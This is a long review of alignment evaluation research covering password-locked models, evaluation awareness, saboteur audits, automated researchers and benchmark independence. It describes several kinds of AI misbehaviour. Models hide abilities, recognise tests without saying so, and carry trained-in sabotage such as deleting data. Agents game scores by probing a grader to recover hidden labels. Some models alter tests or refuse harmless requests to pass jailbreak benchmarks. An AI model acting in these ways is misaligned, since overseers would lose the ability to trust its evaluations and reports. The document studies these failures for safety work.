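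The broad training that turns a model into a chatbot left few or no traces. A tool that depends on such traces would probably miss a flaw that arose during that kind of training, however well it did on the model organisms.

Mixing in other data removed most of the trace. Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 documents about a false fact made the trace much weaker. With equal amounts of both, GPT-5's average grade never exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for getting only the broad topic. However, the models also learned the false facts less well. In a small Llama model, the first 4,000 texts reduced the trace to the normal level but also weakened the false belief the model was supposed to have. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without removing the flaw, and say they can't be sure that no other artefacts remain.

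### Hidden abilities

A similar doubt applies to organisms that conceal an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to solve problems properly when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned each model on good solutions to try to recover the ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single solution was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on solutions from a weaker model often left performance far below the level reached with the password.

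This is encouraging for developers who want to know what a model can do, but the researchers list reasons why an ability that a model hides without such training might be harder to recover. Their lock may amount to one simple rule, whereas natural concealment could depend on the context in complicated ways. They had also trained the models to be especially good at the hidden tasks, which probably made the ability more salient. In a toy experiment, unlocking very small models took two to four times as much data when they had the lock from the start of training as when they acquired it later. The 2024 results therefore show that a little fine-tuning can undo a lock created by fine-tuning, but they are much weaker evidence about concealment that nobody trained for.

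### Can models tell when someone is testing them?

A model organism without any telltale marks could still mislead researchers if it can distinguish a staged test from real use, an ability usually called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this by showing 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asking them which were which. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each company's models, the newest did best. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had reported values of up to 0.83 on a different set of transcripts, and up to 0.95 for tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

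Part of this may come from how the transcripts were made. Li and colleagues found that every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and that a transcript's author accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings. They corrected for some of this. They also used labeled examples to choose the questions that worked best for each model, because they wanted to measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked. A model might not consider whether it is being tested otherwise.

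Developers therefore also count how often a model mentions being tested without any prompting. The results vary widely:

| Model | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoned about being evaluated in tests for scheming | Up to a third of runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mentioned being evaluated, early and late in training | 20%, then 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Mentioned it unprompted / identified the test when asked afterwards | 11.0% / 12.5% |
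| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mentioned it unprompted / identified the test when asked afterwards | 2.3% / 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mentioned it in one alignment evaluation | About 9% |

Li and colleagues cite the first two results, and *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites the last. The figures for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 come from the UK government's AI Security Institute, as cited by Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. The tests differed, so the table doesn't show a trend across all five models. It is still worrying that Opus 4.6 was much better than Opus 4.5 at recognising tests but mentioned them much less. Counting only the mentions would have made the problem seem to be shrinking.

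Looking inside the model might reveal that it recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But a probe could do that by picking up surface differences between the two kinds of prompt. To know whether it detects recognition, researchers would need to know which prompts the model had recognised as tests.

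Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism to supply those labels. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a "§" in its answer whenever it judged that it was being evaluated, and to avoid mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried three kinds of detector, including ten probes, on activations from before the symbol appeared. The detectors came from the original Qwen model, so they didn't depend on the symbol's meaning. None reliably predicted when the symbol would appear.

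Whether this counts against the detectors depends on how good the labels are. The organism used its symbol on nearly 100% of questions from two well-known question sets, MMLU and TruthfulQA. It used the symbol on only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and on 0.2% of a set of staged scenarios that tempt a model to act against its employer. The original Qwen had remarked that it was being evaluated in about 14% of cases on both HarmBench and the staged scenarios. Even when told outright that this was an evaluation, the organism used the symbol in only 0.4% of the staged scenarios. It seems to have learned to mark exam questions, and its labels are little help in studying the scenarios that matter most for safety.

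Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which doing so barely changed open models' answers. *The Evaluation Differential* mentions training at OpenAI that reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement could have come from better recognition of tests.

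Making the scenarios more realistic should help, but people may be poor judges of what looks realistic to a model. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) had people rate 100 scenarios from their alignment benchmark for realism. The average was 4.10 out of 5, but these ratings don't measure how realistic a model would find the scenarios. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether prompts from MASK looked like real use. Larger and newer models mostly answered no, and judged prompts from actual applications far more plausible. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher, though Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have prompted this suspicion.

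Model organisms do have one advantage over ordinary models, which is that their builders can check that the flaw still appears under test conditions, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. If it does, they can rule out that the model recognised the test and suppressed the flaw. An ordinary model that behaves well in a test may have no flaw, or it may have recognised the test.

### Does it help to use several organisms?

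If a technique works on model organisms trained in different ways, it is less likely to depend on traces left by one training method. AuditBench allows this comparison. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions each of the 56 models, makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right. With only an ordinary chat interface, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave it various tools, one at a time.

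The best tool made the model continue many different pieces of raw text outside the usual chat format. It raised the overall success rate to 58.0%, but most of the improvement came from models trained on synthetic documents. Among those models, the ones with weaker training against confessing had a success rate of 86.6%. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse than plain chat.

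The tool unsurprisingly worked on the document-trained models, since continuing raw text resembles the way they learned the behaviour. It might not reveal a flaw with another origin. Similarly, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When a tool made it write the user's side of a conversation, the users it produced claimed to work at Anthropic. This exposed a peculiarity of the training data and led the investigator to the answer.

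The varied set also exposed weaknesses in methods that look inside the model. On document-trained models, these methods raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the training against confessing was weaker, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points when that training was stronger. The researchers had developed all the tools on 12 models with the weaker training, so tuning may explain some of the difference.

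Other comparisons are also hard to interpret. The models trained on conversations were harder to investigate. Half their training data was ordinary chats, which might have diluted the traces, as it did for Minder and colleagues, but the two training methods also differ in other ways.

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that nobody knows which kind of model organism best represents future models, so a tool should be shown to work on many kinds. This is good advice, but consistent results across AuditBench would still leave a lot unsettled. The models in the main results all come from the same Llama model, and each acquired its flaw through narrow training meant to produce it, so a technique could pass on every one by relying on something they share.

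A flaw that arises during ordinary training would at least not have been deliberately trained in. Smith and colleagues discuss models that alter a program's tests to make the program seem to work, or that learn to sound convincing to an automated grader. These cases are more natural but harder to label. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for loan decisions biased by nationality, and it began to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. The model may have been planning to influence the decision, but Smith and colleagues think it had more likely picked up a habit.

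Smith and colleagues suggest testing detectors on specific bad behaviours like these, without claiming that the behaviour is strategic. Researchers could then agree on the labels, and a detector that caught such behaviour would be useful whatever the motive. It might still miss deliberate deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule out that detectors trained on simple cases will also catch deliberate deception, but a developer would want evidence that they do before halting a deployment because a detector had gone off.

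## What happened when near-perfect scores were taken to new data and production models?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a team of AI agents had raised the PGR on a weak-to-strong benchmark from 0.23 to 0.97 in five days. Its researchers then tried the agents' two best methods on maths and code, and one of the agents' methods on a production model. The results were good on maths, mixed on code and within the noise in production.

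### The automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, a small model supervises a larger one, as in the original weak-to-strong study. The small model is a Qwen1.5 with half a billion parameters, and the larger one is a Qwen3 with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. This resembles reward modelling, where the original study had its worst results.

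To set a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods. The first trained the student on all the weak labels, and the second trained it only on the labels the teacher was confident about. The third was a form of unsupervised elicitation, and the fourth trained the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each agent could run experiments and share findings and code with the others. The researchers kept the correct labels out of the agents' workspaces, but an agent could send its predictions to a server and get back a PGR as often as it liked. The researchers also gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and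 made less progress. The nine agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

The agents had an advantage in the comparison with people because they were free to invent methods, while the two researchers tuned published ones. The comparison shows that 0.23 was far from the best possible score, but it does not show that people with the same freedom and time would have done worse than the agents.

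One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, starts with a CCS probe. It treats as "true" the end of the probe's scale that agrees with the weak teacher on most examples, so it needs no correct labels. It gives more weight to examples where the probe and the teacher agree, and adjusts the student to be confident and to give the same answer when the two replies swap places. Like CCS, it might follow a character's opinion instead of the truth, and a good score on chat data doesn't rule that out.

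### Could the agents have gamed the score?

The unlimited submissions make the 0.97 harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was "essentially" a validation set, which developers use to choose between versions of a method. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model from many random starting points, kept the version with the best score, and used it to train the next generation.

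This kind of selection raises the score even without any real improvement. Suppose 100 versions of a method are equally good, and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score will be about 0.12 above the average. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and the same problems appeared.

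The researchers also checked whether the agents were piling up tricks that would work only on this dataset. The methods became more complex at first, but their complexity then levelled off while the PGR kept rising. This is mildly reassuring, but the check would miss gains from picking a lucky starting point, which doesn't make a method more complex.

Agents found more blatant shortcuts on the maths and coding datasets:

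- In maths, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so an agent could ignore the teacher.
- In coding, an agent grouped the solutions by which language model had written them, then worked out which groups contained more correct ones. The researchers had used several models partly to prevent one model's style from giving answers away.
- Agents also ran the code to see whether it worked.
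- Some recovered a few hidden labels by watching how the score responded to changes in their predictions.

None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026), a shorter account of the experiment, notes that the team detected and disqualified such entries. The team developed methods on the chat data, which seemed harder to exploit, and kept the maths and coding data to test whether those methods transferred.

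The benchmark stands in for judgements that nobody can check by running code, such as whether a research plan is sound. A method that runs the code therefore exploits the gap between the benchmark and those judgements, even though it would be a sensible way to review software.

### Shortcuts that survived a change of data

Each dataset had a second test set that differed from the training data. For maths, the training questions came from a large general collection and the second test set came from the AIME competition. For coding, the second test set had harder problems. Researchers often use such shifts to expose shortcuts.

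On both maths and coding, however, methods that exploited patterns in the dataset also scored well on the second test set, probably because the researchers had changed the questions but not how they produced the candidate solutions. If several language models attempt a competition problem, their most common answer may still usually be right. A new test set reveals a shortcut only if it removes the pattern the shortcut depends on. The pneumonia program's shortcut became visible at new hospitals because the link between hospital and diagnosis no longer held there.

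### From chat to maths and code

The researchers next took two methods that the agents had found on chat data and applied them to maths and coding. They could adjust the settings but not add or remove components.

| Method | PGR on maths | PGR on coding |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| The agents' second-best method | 0.75 | Made performance worse |

The best method's 0.47 on coding was still about double what the human-tuned methods achieved. These results make it unlikely that the 0.97 came only from lucky starting points or quirks of the chat data, because neither would carry over to maths. The 0.94 on maths is weaker evidence than it would be on a clean dataset, because the maths data has a known shortcut that a method might partly pick up by accident. Adjusting the settings for each dataset may also have helped, and a user without correct labels would have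 less information for choosing them.

Wen and colleagues say the second method failed because it relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before any training. Those answers were much worse on coding than on maths. The same kind of dependence caused problems in production.

### The trial with Claude Sonnet 4

The method Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 had a PGR of 0.78, according to Wen and colleagues, who describe the trial in more detail than Anthropic or The Decoder. Anthropic calls it the agents' "most effective" method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it the winning one. The trial therefore doesn't show that a method scoring 0.97 on a benchmark achieved nothing in production. No production result has appeared for that method.

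The method they did try uses the strong model to correct the weak teacher's labels:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which of two replies is better, using several prompts and both orders. The difference between its log probabilities for the two answers is its preference margin.
2. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples, using its confidence, the strong model's margins and whether the two agree.
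3. Combine the two opinions with Bayes' rule to get a probability for each label.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, use its predictions to improve the estimates, and go through the process a second time.

To see how this corrects mistakes, suppose the teacher prefers reply A and is right 70% of the time. If the strong model gives A only a 10% chance of being better, the combined probability is

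(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21

and the method overrules the teacher. If the strong model is undecided, at 50%, the combined probability is 0.7 and the teacher's label stands. A strong model with no clear preferences therefore corrects nothing.

This seems to be what happened in production. The base model's preferences between pairs of real chatbot replies were too weak to correct many labels, and the best configuration improved the result by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the preferences badly, because they only asked the model to answer "A" or "B" in a single token and didn't try letting it reason first.

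Their explanation is plausible, and another trial could test it. It also suggests checking whether the margins are small, which a user can do before training anything and without correct labels. Large margins would be less informative, since a model can be confidently wrong.

One failed trial is weak evidence against automated research in general, since the team tried only one method on one dataset, with one way of asking for preferences. The 0.5-point gain could be a sizeable share of the possible improvement if the baseline and ceiling were close together. It could also be luck, especially as it came from the best configuration. Still, there is no evidence yet that these methods help production models.

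Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents develop methods on several datasets and testing those methods on entirely new ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner later had agents optimize for several safety benchmarks at once in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

### Probes that reached Gemini

Google DeepMind had more success with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained them on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, so it takes far less compute than running a second language model on every request.

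The researchers trained the probes on short prompts, but real users may paste in whole codebases. They therefore built test prompts by hiding attack requests in code from public repositories. They also built similar prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, from harmless coding requests.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
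| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, but using only the highest-scoring tokens | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Attention over short windows (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

An attention probe learns which tokens matter most and gives them more weight. It did nearly as well as the selected probe on short attacks, so a benchmark of short prompts would have shown little difference between them. But it missed almost nine in ten long attacks. Even with weighting, a few suspicious tokens have little influence on an average over hundreds of thousands.

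One fix, using only the highest-scoring tokens, caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the harmless prompts. Harmless text has many chances to look suspicious in a long document. The selected probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Kramár and colleagues could also have trained on long prompts, but that was 22 times as expensive.

The findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini, and the researchers call the deployment successful. But the error rates were measured on test sets, not live traffic. The researchers picked the probe after comparing test results, which may make its figures slightly too favourable. Even so, the probe missed 26.25% of attacks that unfolded over several turns of conversation and 42.46% of those that another model had disguised in a story.

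Google had two advantages over researchers working on unsupervised elicitation. Cybersecurity experts could label the attacks, so the probes had reliable training data. Google could also detect the most damaging gap, which was in prompt length, without any labels by measuring its users' prompts.

Kramár and colleagues also let an automated system, AlphaEvolve, search through about 2,500 probe designs. The search closed about half the gap in test error between the attention probe and the best probe, but performance improved less on the test data than on the validation data that guided the search. The researchers think some of the early gains were noise. When they used the same system to write prompts that evade detection, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, because the scoring program counted the resulting lack of a response as a success.

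Their experiments also show that choosing a lucky starting point helps little when the test set is kept separate. They trained each kind of probe from 100 starting points and chose the one with the lowest validation error. This reduced test error by a median of 0.003 compared with a typical starting point. By comparison, the best design's error was 0.039 lower than the averaged linear probe's when both used typical starting points.

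### Reading a model before its release

Auditing techniques tested on model organisms have also been used on production models. In a 2025 game that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four teams found the hidden objective of a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. Anthropic later tested a new interpretability tool on a similar model and also used the tool in audits before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

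Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) call the tool a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and uses no labels for what the activation means.

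The model organism was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that did whatever it believed reward models would score highly, such as putting chocolate in recipes. With the NLA, an AI investigator could work out the cause without seeing the training data. But the researchers had trained this NLA on the layer where earlier work on the same hidden objective had located a relevant feature. The output of NLAs trained at a later layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, mentioned individual biases but not their common cause. The NLA they evaluated on Opus 4.6 used a layer at that depth, so the success on the organism is only indirect evidence about what the tool can find in Opus 4.6.

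The audit itself provides better evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The pattern was similar in four other languages. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data.

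They could check this hypothesis without knowing what the model actually thought, which makes it a good test of the tool. The test doesn't show how often the tool misses something, because nobody has a list of the flaws in Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the descriptions often include false details, and they recommend looking for recurring themes.

The researchers used the NLA to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested without saying so. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. They appeared in 4% of internal coding sessions, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* puts the rate below 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai. The difference is in the expected direction, but the researchers don't claim that these percentages measure how strongly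 the model believes it is in a test. On one evaluation, the NLA found less awareness than the model had openly expressed.

### Testing the audit

An audit may find nothing because the model is safe or because the audit doesn't work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a lighter version of Anthropic's usual audit could identify saboteurs among five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three of the variants to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The auditor, who does the same job in real audits, didn't know which three.

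An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations per audit, and the auditor had two hours to review the results. He identified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the others.

The agent's summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations for the other two, but these were hard to spot among thousands of others, many of which showed unrelated bad behaviour. The auditor found them by reading the worst-scoring conversations. An average can hide a rare and serious problem for much the same reason it hid attacks in long prompts.

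Even the two harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to spot than they would be in a real audit. Other features made the test easier. The saboteurs sometimes sabotaged coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, and nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing. The result supports using the audit to catch open sabotage, but it provides little evidence about whether the audit would catch a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

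### Forecasts that real use could confirm

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* uses traffic from earlier models to estimate how often a new one will misbehave. OpenAI tested this method against what happened after the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking. It recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, such as lying about tool use, before it could observe the real rates.

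For behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, the researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts, one based on the previous model's real-world rates and one on deliberately difficult prompts. The simulation was more accurate in eight of 11 comparisons with one forecast and all four with the other. There were few comparisons, but they are direct evidence of predictive validity, which most safety benchmarks lack. OpenAI could collect this evidence because it could recognise these behaviours in real conversations afterwards, so it couldn't have scored a forecast about deception that nobody can detect.

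## What do several benchmarks, including other people's, add?

A good score on a developer's own benchmark is weak evidence that a technique works, even when nobody has cheated. The developer usually chose the technique because it scored best, which may have happened partly through luck. The developer may also have built the technique and the benchmark on the same wrong assumption. Testing again on new questions of the same kind removes the effect of luck, but exposing the assumption requires a different kind of benchmark.

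### How much luck is in the best score?

As in the April 2026 experiment with automated researchers, picking the best of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. With 150 equally good methods and noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will on average be about 8 points too high. This error grows slowly with the number of methods, from nearly 5 points for ten to nearly 10 for a thousand.

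If a model gets 70% of questions right on average, its score will typically vary by about 3 points from one set of 200 questions to another. When every method is tested on the same questions, they share some of this noise, and the shared part favors none of them. But random differences in training add more noise.

Methods usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner will score about 11 points above the average method, and its true quality will be between 5 and 6 points above average. The developer can estimate how much of the lead was luck by scoring the winner again on questions not used to choose it.

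### Shared blind spots

New questions don't help if they rely on the same assumption as the old ones. Thousands more prompts like those first used to test CCS could have failed to reveal the problem that another group exposed by adding Alice's opinion to the prompts.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports results on both its own tests and other people's. A3 is an automated agent, developed in Anthropic's fellowship programme, that repairs a model's bad behaviour. It starts from one example of the behaviour, generates many kinds of prompt that might trigger it, and fine-tunes the model on most of them. It holds out about a tenth of the kinds, chosen to differ from the rest, as a test.

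One of the behaviours was sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken opinion. On the kinds of prompt that A3 had kept back, the repaired model failed 5.3% of the time. On SycophancyEval, a benchmark by other researchers, it failed 42.0% of the time, down from 68.0% before the repair. Someone who had seen only the first result would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

The two tests may also measure somewhat different things. A3's data are mainly conversations in which the user rejects a correct answer, while SycophancyEval also includes requests for feedback. Even if this explains the difference in results, 5.3% would still be a poor estimate of how often the model is sycophantic, because users also ask for feedback.

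### What is a pass worth?

Suppose a sound technique would pass a new benchmark with probability 0.9, and a technique that exploits the gap would pass it with probability 0.3. A pass then multiplies the odds that the technique is sound by 0.9/0.3 = 3. Starting odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) would become 3 to 4 (about 43%). Three independent passes would multiply the starting odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, giving 27 to 4 (about 87%).

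A failure counts for more than a pass here. A sound technique fails with probability 0.1, and one that exploits a gap from reality fails with probability 0.7, so one failure divides the odds that the technique is sound by 7, while one pass multiplies them by 3.

The multiplication works only if the benchmarks are independent. If all three have the same blind spot, a technique that exploits it to pass the first will also pass the other two, and so will a sound technique that passed the first. The second and third passes therefore add no evidence, and the factor stays at 3. If there is instead an even chance that the second benchmark merely repeats the result of the first, a sound technique that passed the first will pass the second with probability 0.95 and an exploiting one with probability 0.65, so the second pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.5.

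The failures also have to be counted. A technique that exploits the gap would pass three out of ten independent benchmarks on average. A developer who reported only those three would seem to have evidence worth a factor of 27.

The probabilities are invented, and a real benchmark could be much worse at distinguishing sound techniques from those that exploit a gap from reality. If both kinds pass equally often, a pass is no evidence that a technique is sound, regardless of who built the benchmark.

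### What makes benchmarks independent?

Two benchmarks are independent, for this purpose, if the same wrong assumption is unlikely to let a technique pass both. Benchmarks built by different people are more likely to be independent, because the builders may make different guesses about what could go wrong. But builders who have read the same papers may well make the same guess.

The source of the data matters too. In the April 2026 experiment, the new maths questions left a shortcut in place because the candidate solutions still came from the same process. It also helps if the benchmarks differ in format, because a model that resists manipulation in a single question may not resist it in a long conversation or when using tools.

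Chen and colleagues used a rule of this kind in August 2026 when they assembled several benchmarks for each of ten safety problems. They included a benchmark only if it differed from the others for the same problem in its subject area, the way its data were made, its scoring method or its form of interaction. Requiring only one difference is a fairly weak rule, because two benchmarks on different subjects could use the same language model as a judge. A technique that happened to produce the kind of output that judge scores highly would then do well on both.

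Benchmarks can also differ in what causes the failure they test for. A model may state a falsehood because a user pressures it or because it was instructed to lie, and a fix for one may not help with the other. Chen and colleagues chose hidden benchmarks with the same cause as the ones they optimized, since they wanted to know whether a fix carries over to new material. Passing them is therefore little evidence that the fix works when the cause is different.

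The same problem arises when people combine results into an overall judgement of safety. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that such a judgement will probably rely on several pieces of evidence with correlated uncertainties. They also expect errors in automated research to be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, ten reassuring results from the same automated researcher could all contain the same mistake.

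Few people have a strong reason to build a test that might show a technique doesn't work. Its developers have the least reason, unless they plan to rely on it themselves. Critics can build a reputation by breaking a well-known method, but an obscure one may never attract critics, and few people outside the original team used the tampering benchmarks. Such tests can be worth the effort, because in adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to fool models, published defences have often failed once other people wrote tests aimed at them. A company about to deploy a technique has a practical reason to pay for these tests, though it may also be under pressure to launch on time.

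### Ten failures at once

The August 2026 study had AI agents improve models on several benchmarks at once, then tested the results elsewhere. People can already recognise and measure its ten problems, so it is an easier case than unsupervised elicitation, but it is still useful evidence about how far success on a set of benchmarks carries over.

For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in writing before seeing any result. Another copy of Claude checked the code. The method could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one processor to train a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents could see one another's results.

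The agents knew which three to five benchmarks they were trying to improve on but never saw the test questions. A further benchmark stayed hidden from them. On each scored benchmark, the researchers measured

headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This resembles PGR, but with a perfect score as the ceiling.

They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 1% of the headroom on three benchmarks averages about 60%, but its geometric mean is 20%. A method that doesn't beat the baseline on every benchmark scores zero. An agent therefore can't make up for ignoring one benchmark by doing very well on the others.

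| Problem | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed | What the hidden benchmark changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | Choices between reward and ethics in text adventures |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% | Tasks that involve using tools |
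| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | An unseen family of disguises |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% | Scenes with two people, and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | A regulation missing from the scored set |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% | New games from one of the scored benchmarks |
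| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | Longer conversations based on a false premise |

The top-scoring method for each of the ten problems also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The luck described above doesn't affect this result, because the researchers didn't use the hidden benchmark to choose those methods. The methods also kept their advantage on that benchmark when the researchers used them to train other models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

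The benchmarks differed more for some problems than for others. The three scored benchmarks for deception are all parts of MASK, the honesty benchmark whose role-play examples Smith and colleagues criticised. For power seeking and privacy, the hidden test is another part of a benchmark the agents were already optimizing for. Passing these hidden tests is weaker evidence of progress than passing the one for prompt injection, which comes from different researchers and involves a different kind of task.

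The single score can also hide uneven results. The best method for sycophancy closed about 68% of the headroom on requests for feedback and 33% on a test of social sycophancy. Its geometric mean across the three benchmarks was 26%, so it must have closed less than 10% on the third, which tests whether a wrong belief in the question changes the model's answer. That benchmark is the closest of the three to what the study means by sycophancy.

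### Did the models get worse at other things?

Anthropic says in its summary that the methods improved safety "without degrading capabilities". But according to the study's appendix, the researchers rejected a method only if a model's score on general knowledge, school maths or instruction-following fell clearly outside the range of uncertainty. With tests of 200 to 300 questions, a method could pass despite a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points.

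Instruction-following got worse for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one drop could be noise, but ten out of ten are hard to dismiss. The method with the best safety score, 96% on reward hacking, also lost 10 points on school maths. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, another version of the paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) claim only that the methods "largely" preserve capability, and they omit "reliably" from the title.

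### When the agents had only one benchmark

The researchers also let a team of agents optimize for a single prompt-injection benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on the two parts of Tensor Trust, a benchmark of attacks from an online game. The negative figure means the model became easier to attack on that part.

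However, the same method closed 69.4% of the headroom on InjecAgent, the hidden benchmark for prompt injection in the main study. If InjecAgent had been the only outside test, the method would have looked like a general solution. Open Prompt Injection and InjecAgent are probably more similar to each other than either is to the game. InjecAgent was hidden, made by other people and in a different format, yet it took two further tests to show that the method was not general.

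A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave each of three teams of eight agents a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. On three benchmarks that a team had not optimized for, its winning method made almost no difference on average, with one of the three scores rising and the other two falling.

Part of the reason is that a model can resist every jailbreak by refusing everything. The researchers checked for this separately, and the methods that failed the check closed far more headroom than those that passed, 80.1% against 28.6% on HarmBench. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. A benchmark made up only of harmful requests can't distinguish indiscriminate refusal from good judgement. Adding someone else's set of harmful requests wouldn't help, because a model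 that always refuses would pass both.

Chen and colleagues conclude that agents should optimize for as many benchmarks as possible. That should give better methods, but it leaves fewer benchmarks to serve as outside tests. For example, SycophancyEval was an outside test for A3 but a target in this study.

### Petri as a held-out test

The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditing tool. One language model invents a scenario to bring out the bad behaviour and talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns. A judge then rates the worst thing the model did from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The researchers had picked each method from among the leaders by its score on the hidden benchmark, so that benchmark was no longer a clean test. Petri was still a clean test because nobody had used its audits to develop or choose the methods in the main study.

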